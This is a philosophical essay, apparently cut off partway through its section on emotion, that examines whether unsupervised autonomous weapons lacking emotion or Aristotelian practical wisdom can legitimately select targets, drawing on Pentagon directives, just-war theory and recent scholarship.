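# Whether machines without emotion or practical wisdom can legitimately choose military targets, even with non-lethal munitions

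## What it means for a machine to choose a target, and what counts as non-lethal

An autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage targets without further human input once a person has activated it. Engaging a target means applying force to it, whether lethal or not. Navies have relied on a few such systems since the 1970s, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Governments have discussed newer ones in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, lists several main worries, including gaps in accountability, doubts about whether these weapons fit just-war practice, and moral unease about machines taking human lives.

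Most of this debate concerns weapons that kill. Some critics go further and hold that an unsupervised machine may not pick its own targets even when it fires something meant to stun, repel or disable. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Choosing a military target legitimately takes emotion and practical wisdom.
2. Machines have neither.
3. In an unsupervised weapon system, no human supplies them at the moment of choice.
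4. So the choice of target in such a system is illegitimate, whatever the munition.

"Practical wisdom" translates Aristotle's *phronesis*, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for and do it for the right reasons. "Unsupervised" means no human is both watching the system and able to stop an engagement in time.

The argument is separate from the complaint that these weapons are inaccurate, though the two are easily confused. In *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), a panel at a Red Cross conference, one speaker gave three reasons these weapons are horrifying: the machines themselves select whom to harm, humans have no role in the decision, and the machines have too little information to be accurate. Better sensors might fix the inaccuracy, but they would not put a human back into the decision. They would give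 the machine practical wisdom only if wisdom meant having more facts, and Aristotle did not understand it that way.

### Three senses of "legitimate"

A choice of target may be legitimate because it is morally permissible, meaning that nobody does wrong by making it or arranging for it. It may instead be legitimate because it is lawful, or because whoever makes it is entitled to. Someone can choose correctly without being entitled to choose, as when a spectator at a trial reaches the right verdict on the right evidence but has no authority to impose it.

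Three rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, apply to the choice of targets. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to minimize harm to civilians, including warning them where circumstances permit. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace distinction and precautions to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which also contains the proportionality rule.

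None of these rules mentions emotion or wisdom. A critic who uses "illegitimate" to mean "unlawful" must therefore show either that applying the rules requires practical wisdom, or that the rules require human beings to make the judgement themselves. The proportionality rule offers the strongest support for the first claim, because the treaty gives no formula for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive".

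On the moral reading, the amount of harm would normally matter, so a munition that only stings should weaken the critic's case. The words "whatever the munition" fit better with the reading about entitlement, since a courtroom spectator has no more right to impose a fine than a prison term. But the critic must then explain why entitlement to choose targets should depend on emotion and wisdom at all, when armies ordinarily decide it by rank and orders.

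The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It holds the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to the law of war, but does not require any of them to pick each target. On that approach, the commander who sends the weapon out has made the targeting decision and is entitled to make it. A critic must argue that permission given in advance does not extend to targets the commander did not pick.

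Whether machines "choose" at all is also disputed. Lundgren and Wood hold that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law. If they are right, the machine makes no choice that could be illegitimate, because only the designers and the commander make choices. The objection to machines choosing targets still holds if it is reworded to say that a process determines which person gets hit, while nobody fit to decide has considered that person. This wording also places the blame more sensibly, on the people who started the process.

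### The steps of targeting

Target selection is one step in an attack, which the US military divides into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Lundgren and Wood use this sequence to argue that it matters which steps a machine performs as well as how independently it performs them. They are much less troubled by a machine that tracks a target a human has identified than by one that finds the target and leaves a human to track it.

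A different division is more useful for the argument about wisdom because it shows what a human can decide in advance. Someone has to set the class of permitted targets and the limits of place and time. Then a person or machine has to identify a member of that class, select that particular target, engage it, and break off if circumstances change.

Two weapons divide the steps differently between human and machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2016 briefing for the US Congress, describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and strikes a hostile radar when it detects one. The same briefing describes gun towers that South Korea had placed in the demilitarised zone. The towers could fire autonomously, but orders at the time required a human to consent first. The table shows whether a human or the machine takes each step, on the simplest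 assumptions about each design.

| Step | Radar-homing missile that loiters | Armed sentry that needs consent | Armed sentry with the consent step removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the class of target | Human (enemy radars) | Human (intruders in the zone) | Human (intruders in the zone) |
| Set limits of place and time | Human (search area, flight time) | Human (field of fire, hours of operation) | Human (field of fire, hours of operation) |
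| Identify | Machine | Machine, with a human check | Machine |
| Select | Machine | Human | Machine |
| Engage | Machine | Machine, after human consent | Machine |
| Break off | Machine, unless a human has a recall link | Human | Machine, unless a human is watching and has time to act |

Some radar-homing missiles are less autonomous. If the pilot picks a particular radar before launch, a human has chosen the target and the missile only steers toward it.

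The Harpy and the sentry without consent have almost identical columns, yet few people would judge them alike. A radar emits a signal that little else gives off, whereas a figure crossing a fence at night may be an infiltrator, a deserter or a farmer. Lundgren and Wood note that machines generally verify platforms more reliably than they assess people and their status as combatants. Choosing a target therefore requires less practical wisdom when the target is an emitter, although a radar may have a crew, and anyone making this argument has to account for them.

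Directive 3000.09 distinguishes setting a class of targets from selecting a target. Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a specific group, so an officer who instructs a weapon to attack any tank of a given model in a given valley has set a class and an area but has not selected a target.

The Congressional Research Service doubted that human target selection was a good test of autonomy. When a cruise missile hits a suspected base, people may have come and gone since the launch, and no human designated the particular individuals who die. Unguided bombs often kill people whom nobody had detected, yet nobody calls either weapon autonomous. By contrast, most people would consider a robot with a gun autonomous if it were sent to kill everyone at an address, even if a human chose the address.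 The briefing proposed two scales instead. Target specificity is how narrowly the human has described the target in place, time and kind, and execution flexibility is how wide a range of actions the weapon can take by itself. Ship defences score high on specificity and low on flexibility, which may be why they have drawn so little protest.

This is a problem for premise 3. If nobody considered the individuals inside a bombed barracks, then the absence of a human mind at the moment of selection is nothing new in war. A critic can answer that humans chose the building and accepted responsibility for whoever was inside, whereas the sentry distinguishes between people by their features and uses those differences to decide whether to fire. That is a fair answer, but it grants that human judgement exercised some time before the strike can be enough, provided that the humans defined the target narrowly.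 How narrowly they must define it, and how long before the strike they can do so, remain in dispute.

### Approving, supervising, and neither

Military writers describe human involvement in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon does this with nobody able to stop it.

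Directive 3000.09 calls the first arrangement semi-autonomous. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. Even a homing missile that locks on to its target only after launch can qualify, if tactics maximize the probability that its seeker will detect only what the operator selected.

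Whether a weapon is supervised depends as much on the speed of the engagement as on whether an operator is present. The directive describes an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". According to the Congressional Research Service, C-RAM, a land-based gun system that US forces used in Iraq against rockets and mortar shells, has to detect, target and fire too quickly for a human operator to take part. A soldier beside it can switch it off if it starts to go wrong, but cannot intervene in any single interception, so premise 3 applies to each interception as it would to a weapon with no operator.

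### A broad definition and its critics

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so little changed.

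Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view, since the International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaigners share its outline, and they object that it is too broad. It covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines (which the directive excludes in a separate clause). Read literally, it also covers combat dogs and human soldiers, who select and engage targets without further input. It might even cover a chatbot that seeks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Yet it excludes a weapon that has temporarily broken down, because such a weapon cannot select anything. They propose limiting the term to machine-based weapons, adding "if properly functioning", and treating the result as a base on which lawyers or engineers specify the rest: which functions are autonomous, whether the designers meant the weapon to kill, and whether it is for anti-personnel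 use (against people) or anti-materiel use (against objects). By contrast, the definition that government experts negotiated in Geneva makes loss of life part of the term's meaning.

Narrower definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Under such a definition, the argument would apply to no existing weapon. The definition would also weaken premise 2, because a machine that understood a commander's intent would already have some of the understanding that the premise says machines lack.

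The broad definition has the opposite problem. If the argument covers everything the Pentagon's wording covers, then premise 1 implies that shooting down an unmanned rocket takes emotion and practical wisdom, which is hard to believe. The argument's defenders would do better to confine it to the selection of people, and of objects with people in or near them. Including such objects makes sense because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, anti-materiel weapons may kill by design when they attack crewed platforms, and debris from an intercepted missile can land on a town.

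The American wording may change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump had ordered the Defense Department to update the directive by early September 2026. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the 90-day timetable and asked what it meant for the safety of American and allied forces. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, at a time when "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition.

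### What makes a munition non-lethal

A non-lethal munition is designed to incapacitate, repel or disable without killing. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.03E* (2013), the American policy on such weapons, covers those "explicitly designed and primarily employed" to incapacitate people or materiel immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injury and unwanted damage. The policy does not require that these weapons never kill, but it does expect their effects to be "relatively reversible", a phrase highlighted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*.

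The main means work in quite different ways, and each has its own way of going wrong:

- Impact rounds are rubber, plastic or beanbag projectiles that bruise and knock people back. A hit to the head at short range can kill.
- Irritants such as pepper spray and tear gas sting the eyes and airways. In a closed room the dose builds up, and people may crush one another on the way out.
- Electric shock weapons make the muscles seize, so that the target drops. Much then depends on what the target was standing on.
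- Acoustic devices project warnings or painfully loud sound over long distances. Close up they can do lasting damage to hearing.
- Heat beams use millimetre waves to heat nerve endings in the skin until the person moves away, which assumes that the person is able to.
- Jamming blocks the radio signals by which a vehicle or drone navigates or receives orders. If the machine is in the air, it may come down on somebody.

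In each case, the same device can have different effects depending on the range, the place and the person it is used on. Lundgren and Wood conclude that lethality generally depends more on how a system is used than on the system itself. A household hammer can kill, and high explosive need not if the attacker aims it only at unoccupied objects. They prefer to speak of weapons *designed to be less lethal*. They make a possible exception for systems that work purely through the electromagnetic spectrum, computer networks or information, which designers might be able to make entirely non-lethal. Their own account of electronic warfare counts against this exception, since it describes danger to people when navigation fails or someone misidentifies an aircraft. The injury records show how often the other means kill or maim.

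A non-lethal weapon can still be unlawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare. According to War on the Rocks, when President Clinton sought the Senate's approval for the treaty in 1994, he promised to speed up work on alternatives because of this ban.

Non-lethal weapons are also often used against noncombatants rather than enemy soldiers. DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre on weapons research, notes that blunt-impact rounds and pepper spray stopped or dispersed noncombatants who threatened troops in Kosovo, Iraq, Haiti and Afghanistan. A machine in that role would have to judge which members of a crowd had become dangerous, without a uniform or radar signal to identify them. Its choice could also affect who is shot with lethal weapons. *Nonlethal Weapons and Intermediate Force* observes that American policy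 also supports using non-lethal weapons to make lethal ones more effective. An irritant can drive a person out of cover, or a shock can hold a person still, which makes that person easier to shoot.

Directive 3000.09 covers both lethal and non-lethal force. Three senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. A non-lethal weapon is exempt from this review only if its force is also non-kinetic and its targets are materiel. An autonomous launcher that selected people in a crowd and fired rubber bullets at them would therefore need the same approvals as one with live ammunition. Even an autonomous jammer used against drones might not be exempt, because the exemption refers to the policy on non-lethal weapons, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists, does not apply to electronic warfare.

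## The argument that choosing targets takes practical wisdom

The critics' first premise is that legitimately choosing a military target requires emotion and practical wisdom. The claim about wisdom goes back to Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle explains what practical wisdom is and why nobody can learn it from a manual.

### Practical wisdom in Aristotle

Aristotle separates practical wisdom from technical skill (*techne*) and from theoretical knowledge, whose highest form he calls *sophia*. Technical skill is skill in making things. Its product is separate from the work of making it, so a buyer can judge a ship without knowing what the builder was thinking. Theoretical knowledge concerns what could not be otherwise, such as the truths of geometry. Practical wisdom concerns what people can change by acting. Someone who has it deliberates well about what is good for human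 beings and acts accordingly. The aim is to act well rather than to make a product.

Aristotle distinguishes skill from wisdom by observing that a person who makes a mistake on purpose has more skill than one who makes the same mistake by accident, but less wisdom. A marksman who misses deliberately may still be excellent, but a soldier who deliberately shoots the wrong person is further from wisdom than one who misjudged in good faith. Accurate aim is therefore a technical skill in Aristotle's sense, and a machine can have plenty of it.

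He also distinguishes wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to find means to any end, good or bad. He holds that practical wisdom requires good character, because character sets the right ends and a wise person deliberates about the means to them. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), writing for American officers in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, conclude from this that a system can produce technically sound decisions and still bypass the process that constitutes moral judgement.

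Practical wisdom deals with particulars because every action happens in particular circumstances. Aristotle gives the example of someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but not which meats are light. That person will cure nobody, and someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome will do better. Similarly, a sentry who knows not to target civilians still has to tell whether the figure at the fence is a civilian.

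People become familiar with particulars through experience, which takes time. Aristotle observes that young people can be brilliant at geometry, yet nobody thinks them wise. He advises listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say, because experience has taught them to see what is right. Ringquist and Thompson add the account of habit from Book II, in which people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. On this view, wisdom comes from years of making choices, so it is hard to attribute to a machine.

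### Whether anyone can codify moral judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turned these ideas into two arguments against autonomous weapons in a 2015 paper, "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons". They wanted objections that better technology could never remove, and that would not count equally against driverless cars. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critical essay on their paper, sets out the first argument roughly as follows:

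1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The argument applies to targeting only if we add a further premise from just war theory, that whoever chooses whom to attack must be able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them.

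Prominent philosophers have supported the second step. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that moral judgement does not rest on general principles at all, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. A more modest view, that true moral principles exist but people need judgement to apply them, is enough for the argument and much easier to defend.

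Purves, Jenkins and Strawser spend little time on the first step. They think it fairly obvious that computers follow step-by-step instructions, and that a programmer would therefore have to write the principles down.

If the argument is sound, no machine of this kind will ever exercise moral judgement, however good its sensors become. But it doesn't follow that machines would choose wrong targets more often than people do, because a well-engineered machine without any judgement might pick the same targets as a wise officer.

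Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, similarly argues for a law of war that draws on "situated judgement", emotion and imagination, and that no algorithm could replace. This would help a critic who uses "illegitimate" to mean "unlawful", but Kalpouzos presents it as an understanding of law that scholars should work towards, and he criticises mainstream legal thought for treating law as something close to logic. His argument therefore does not show that the law, as states now apply it, requires a human to make each choice.

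### Three people approach a depot

In a hypothetical case, an army posts an armed sentry robot at a fuel depot outside a village. One night it detects three people walking towards the fence, one of them carrying a long object. Its instructions permit it to fire on anyone who crosses an outer line after dark, sends no friendly signal, is probably carrying a weapon and ignores a loudspeaker warning. The man with the long object meets all four conditions, so the robot is allowed to fire on him.

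| What the rule captures | What the rule misses | What a wise guard would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Three people have crossed the outer line after dark | Why they have come | They are on the lit road in full view, when a ditch would have hidden them |
| The object is 1.4 metres long and the software rates it a probable rifle | What its owner is using it for | The man leans on it at every second step |
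| They send no friendly signal | Whether they are enemies or villagers | Shells hit the village an hour ago, and the depot has the only lights for miles |
| They kept walking after the warning | Whether they heard and understood it | People who have just been near an explosion are often deaf for a while |

The guard would probably hold fire, shine a lamp on the group, call out again and send for a medic. A guard with practical wisdom would also be suspicious enough to have somebody watch the ditch, since raiders might have sent the three ahead as a distraction.

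The shelling in the right-hand column does not support the critics, because it is a fact that an engineer could feed to the robot in reports. The engineer could also add a rule about people who lean on what they carry. Raiders would then learn to limp, and the engineer would need another rule for limps that switch from one leg to the other. The guard needed no rule to see that this limp mattered, and needs none to become suspicious when it changes legs. According to the critics, the engineer would never finish adding rules, because any fact can come to matter and no list settles in advance which ones will.

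Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe this ability as a sensitivity to what matters. They observe that something important can make people pause even when they were not looking for it. They also think a targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers whom the law allows it to attack and still miss reasons for leaving them alone. Their examples are the "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier has in his sights an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. They object that the machine cannot detect the features that raise the question of whether shooting such a person is wrong, though they take no position on the answer.

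But the depot case compares the robot with a wise guard, and an army may not have one to post. A tired or frightened guard might notice none of this and shoot.

### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose the engineers succeed after all. The robot spares villagers and stops raiders as reliably as the best guard in the army. The second argument of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser is meant to apply even then:

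1. People who choose whom to attack in war must act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have certain attitudes, such as a belief and a desire that together explain the act, or a recognition that something counts in favour of it.
3. The machines in question have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine that selects a target does not act for the right reasons, even when it selects the right target.
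5. So there is a moral objection to letting it select targets.

Two imagined soldiers support the first step. One is a racist who enlists to kill members of a group he hates, but obeys every law of war. The other is a sociopath who attacks only lawful targets, although moral reasons mean nothing to him. Many people would object to a policy of deploying such soldiers, even if they never harmed the wrong person. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath.

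One way to link practical wisdom to the right to choose targets is to hold that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only towards opponents who can understand what it means to take a life. A machine without that understanding would then have no right to choose them as targets, however rarely it made mistakes. But this is an extra moral claim that needs its own defence, and it fits killing better than the use of force in general.

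Even if the argument is sound, it does not justify an absolute ban. The people who proposed it accept that it could be outweighed, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They distinguish between empirical mistakes (getting the facts wrong), moral mistakes (acting on the wrong moral judgement) and practical mistakes (carrying out a sound decision badly, perhaps too late). They grant that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes.

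*Should we stop killer robots* supports the point with a hypothetical example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement selects an inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. In a hundred engagements, the machine would make fifteen fewer wrongful attacks. Anyone who still prefers the soldier has to explain to the fifteen extra victims why his better reasons matter more than their lives.

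Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also accept the odd consequence that the argument counts against a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not against an ordinary one, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill. They add that the improvement might still make it the better weapon overall.

The comparison with the sociopath is also open to doubt. Wood and Rebera agree with Lundgren and Wood that machines never choose or act. If so, a robot cannot fail to act for the right reasons, any more than an artillery shell can. The requirement to act for the right reasons applies only to the people who deploy the robot, and their reasons may be good. A defender of the comparison can reply that none of those reasons concerned the particular person the robot hit, but an army's reasons for bombing a barracks don't concern the particular people inside either.

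### Trained systems do not run on written rules

The most direct reply to the first argument, as *Should we stop killer robots* points out, is that machine learning lets a system infer its own principles from many sample cases, so nobody has to write them down. The essay also mentions emulating a human brain in silicon, and warns against declaring what artificial intelligence can never do, since such claims tend to be disproven.

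Some writers use Aristotle himself to make this reply. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) starts from his view that people acquire practical wisdom through realistic experience, not teaching. It concludes that engineers could not program wisdom into a machine beforehand and that the machine would have to learn it. Don Howard applies the idea to weapons in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022) and a later, shorter essay, *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. He concedes that nobody can write a rule for every contingency. He proposes keeping programmed legal limits but adding neural networks that develop habits of moral response, much as children do. He answers the objection that people disagree about which morality to teach by arguing that the Geneva Conventions already provide a widely accepted standard for war.

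Wood and Rebera argue that no training could cover every factor that might bear on a decision to use lethal force. That is true, but no one's upbringing covers every factor either, and wise people can still judge cases unlike any they have met. Critics need to show that machines apply what they have learned to new cases less well than people do, which is an empirical question.

Another answer is that a trained system is opaque, meaning that nobody can tell how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. If a trained sentry held fire at the depot, its operators might not know whether it had responded to the limp or to the street lighting. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who favours autonomous weapons, objects to moral learning for a similar reason. He wants a machine that can reconstruct a justification for its choice and whose behaviour an operator can predict. Howard replies that people are unpredictable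 too, and that their justifications are often rationalisations after the fact. But an army can question a guard, compare his story with other witnesses' and retrain or remove him, whereas a fault in one trained sentry is likely to be present in every copy.

The critics' most fundamental reply is that training a network differs in kind from forming a character. According to Wood and Rebera, Aristotelian habituation shapes feelings as well as behaviour, so that people come to enjoy acting well and to feel ashamed of disgraceful acts. *The Virtuous Machine* quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who describes practical wisdom as uniting thought, perception, feeling and movement. A network that adjusts its internal weights to reduce an error score does not obviously do any of this. But this reply relies on feeling, so whether it succeeds depends on the other half of the first premise.

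Wood and Rebera also suggest that if human judgement could be codified, engineers could have coded it already, and probably would have. At most, this shows that nobody has written down the rules. A network can recognise a face even though its designers cannot state the rules it uses, so a machine might have an ability that nobody can codify. The first argument therefore does not rule out all possible machines, but it is still a good reason to distrust those that work from lists of conditions. The argument about right reasons is unaffected because it does not depend on how the machine is built.

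### Soldiers have rules of engagement too

Human soldiers also follow rules about when they may open fire, and few people think that following these rules of engagement takes Aristotelian practical wisdom. If a soldier may legitimately fire because the rules permit it, it would seem that a machine applying the same rules may too.

Critics answer that soldiers have to interpret the rules. Wood and Rebera note that practical rules generally have exceptions, and that recognising an exception takes more than applying a further rule, because that rule would need another rule for when it applied, and so on without end. Ringquist and Thompson make the same point about officers, who must fit doctrine to the circumstances, and they think this distinguishes command from mere compliance. A soldier given the robot's instructions could call his sergeant if he saw three people struggling along a road.

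This is a good answer, but it raises a difficulty about how much wisdom the first premise requires. Armies write rules of engagement partly because they do not want to depend on each soldier's judgement. Many soldiers are young, and on Aristotle's account young people have not lived long enough to be wise. If only practically wise people could legitimately select targets, much of the infantry would be selecting them illegitimately.

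The critic can argue instead that a soldier may need only enough judgement to notice that something is wrong, ask for advice and refuse a plainly criminal order. This weaker requirement is more plausible, but a machine might meet part of it by stopping and asking a human whenever a case was unclear. An unsupervised machine could stop but would have nobody to ask.

Arkin's design shows how much a machine can do with rules alone. According to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, his robot cannot fire unless every relevant legal rule and rule of engagement is satisfied, and it holds fire when uncertain. Howard applies this to the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He argues that a drone built to Arkin's plan would have carried the coordinates of protected sites and would not, on its own, have fired on the hospital. If he is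 right, a simple rule would have prevented an attack that human judgement failed to prevent.

The depot is a harder case because a robot that holds fire when uncertain will spare the villagers but may also let raiders reach the fuel. The robot will hold fire only if its software classifies the case as uncertain, and in the example it rated the walking stick a probable rifle. Howard acknowledges that another army could make firing the default. The machine's caution comes from whoever set the default and decided how much doubt should stop it from firing.

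### Some choices need little wisdom

Even if rules cannot capture all of morality, they may still capture some of it. *A case for "killer robots"* reports an argument along these lines by Burri (2018), that it is enough if a conscientious commander deploys a robot only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make lethal force permissible. The robot need not reason well about every situation or replace soldiers everywhere.

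Missile defence is the clearest example, since an incoming missile has no intentions to misread. Even Wood and Rebera, who stress human judgement, allow that a commander might hand the whole targeting process for incoming missiles and drones to a machine. Howard contrasts Britain's Brimstone missile with an autonomous checkpoint sentry. In its autonomous mode, Brimstone only has to tell types of vehicle apart, such as tanks and passenger cars, within a set area, while the sentry would have to make far more sophisticated distinctions.

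A critic who fully accepted Dancy's view might deny that any fixed set of conditions is sufficient to justify an attack, since some further fact could always change the verdict. The crew of a tank might be trying to surrender, or refugees might be sheltering behind it. But if the mere possibility of such exceptions ruled out a weapon, it would rule out most artillery too.

The critic would do better to accept the easy cases and ask who decides that a setting is easy, and whether it will stay that way. The philosopher Robert Sparrow takes a similar position in *Robots and respect*. He grants that autonomous weapons might be ethical in constrained roles against particular sorts of targets, but thinks their use against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. This is another reason to limit the first premise to choosing people as targets,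 and perhaps only where civilians may be present, as at the depot.

### Wisdom exercised beforehand

Burri's argument also places practical wisdom earlier, in the commander's judgement about where and when the weapon may safely operate. If the commander has already made that judgement, perhaps nobody needs to exercise judgement when the weapon selects a target. The absence of a human at that moment would then not be enough to make the choice illegitimate.

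Wood and Rebera give the fullest account of what such a commander would have to do. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions can exhaust. A commander might face an enemy who is massing forces but has not yet attacked. She can handle the present threats herself, but if the enemy opened a second front or began sabotage behind her lines, she would have more decisions than she could make well. She might then let software sort surveillance data, or let interceptors launch automatically on certain triggers, and keep her attention for harder choices.

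Under their conditions, a commander should deploy an opaque system only when she expects that she would otherwise run short of judgement, and when simpler systems and other people cannot take over enough of the work. If she does not understand what mistakes the system might make, she should not use it. If she understands this only partly, she should set tight limits on where and when it operates and conservative rules for firing.

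A weakness of this account is that the commander must assess her own condition, and exhaustion is likely to distort her assessment. Wood and Rebera offer no way to measure how much judgement someone has left. As a safeguard, they say superiors should withhold such systems from commanders who lack the honesty and self-knowledge to judge their own limits.

Aristotle gives some support to the idea that practical wisdom can be exercised in advance. In Book VI he treats lawmaking as a form of practical wisdom, although lawmakers never meet most of the people their laws affect. Lang (2023) builds on this view in *Regulating Weapons*. He worries that virtue ethics can tempt people to think a good person need not be bound by rules, and he looks for virtue in how people make the rules. In his account, good laws come from deliberation that combines expert knowledge with opinions people have formed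 by living together.

The critics' best answer seems to come from Book V, where Aristotle explains why good laws are not enough. A law must be general, so sooner or later it gives the wrong result in a case the lawmaker did not foresee. Somebody must then correct it by asking what the lawmaker would have said if present. Aristotle calls this *equity*, and compares it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. A commander who sets limits for an unsupervised weapon is in the lawmaker's position, but nobody can correct those limits when they give the wrong result.

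The commander at the depot might have approved the robot's instructions while the village was quiet, days before the shells fell. He could have prepared for some surprises by letting the robot fire only on people who had cut through a second fence, having it shut down after any nearby explosion, or making its permission expire every few hours. Such limits reduce the number of cases that need correcting, perhaps to almost none for a missile interceptor that is active for a few minutes, but a sentry posted for weeks beside a village will still leave many.

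*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" so that commanders carry moral and legal responsibility for autonomous weapons. Its discussion of command quotes the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who warned that no model of war can support a commander at all times and that "talent and genius operate outside the rules". His warning also applies to the directives because, although they can make clear who is responsible for what the weapon does, a commander writes them before the events they cover.

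### Losing judgement through disuse

Commanders can exercise wisdom beforehand only if they have already acquired it, and Ringquist and Thompson fear that software will deprive officers of the practice that develops it. They write about decision aids, programs that recommend targets or plans but leave the final decision to people. If character forms through repeated acts, then an officer who accepts a program's recommendations day after day develops a disposition to accept them. Ringquist and Thompson call this *moral deskilling*, and argue that it can happen even when the software makes decisions more accurate and less biased.

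Deskilling would weaken an officer's judgement over a career, including on days when the software was unavailable. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which leads to mistakes in particular decisions.

Ringquist and Thompson argue from Aristotle and do not measure officers' judgement before and after the use of such programs. They discuss Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, where by late 2023 the process was producing recommendations for lethal attacks in twenty seconds or less, but they expressly decline to say whether the officers involved lost any judgement. They also compare reliance on software to *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. The argument from habit works without this comparison, which fits poorly because a weak-willed person acts against his own better judgement, while an officer who defers to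 a program may sincerely believe that it is more reliable than his own judgement.

Lang reports that Cappuccio and colleagues, also virtue ethicists, apply a similar argument to robots that do the fighting themselves. They hold that combatants develop courage and wisdom partly by facing danger and making decisions under it. If robots took over, the people who designed and controlled them would lose that chance and might become more casual about death and destruction. Over time, this would weaken the case for exercising wisdom in advance. The first commanders to set limits for sentry robots would have stood guard themselves or supervised people who did, but their successors might set the same limits without that experience.

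Wood and Rebera's recommendation to hand over tasks in order to save judgement is compatible with this view, because the two concern different periods of time. A commander who is close to exhaustion may judge better in the short term if a machine takes over some of her work, but an army whose officers always hand over that work will eventually have officers with little judgement to save. Wood and Rebera also describe a new kind of experience that might replace part of what is lost. Operators can get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, and learn to tell when it is near its limits. That would make them better at judging the machine, but not necessarily at judging the people it might target.

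Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose artificial intelligence. They recommend that officers learn to plan both with and without it, and that training with AI tools should also teach officers not to rely on them too much. For unsupervised sentry robots, the equivalent would be exercises in which future commanders take the robot's place at the fence and have to decide for themselves whether to fire.

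## The argument that choosing targets takes emotion

The critics' first premise requires emotion as well as practical wisdom, and the two overlap, because Aristotle's wise person also has the right feelings, such as pleasure in acting well. But people who think a machine needs emotion to choose a target may mean any of three things:

- Emotion helps a person notice what matters morally.
- Emotion restrains people from killing, through compassion, guilt and reluctance.
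- Only a being that can feel and die can show respect for the person it attacks.

A guard at the fuel depot could illustrate them all. Pity might make the guard notice the man's limp, and reluctance to kill might make him look again before firing. If he fired anyway, the man would at least be killed by someone who understood what death was.

The claims about noticing and restraint are about how soldiers and machines behave, so evidence could refute them. The claim about respect would be an objection even to a machine that never made a mistake.

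### Noticing through feeling

Feelings direct attention. Someone who pities a shivering child has noticed the cold without looking for it. A person who felt nothing might have the same information but miss the part that mattered. On this view, a machine without emotion could overlook a reason to hold fire even though its cameras had recorded it.

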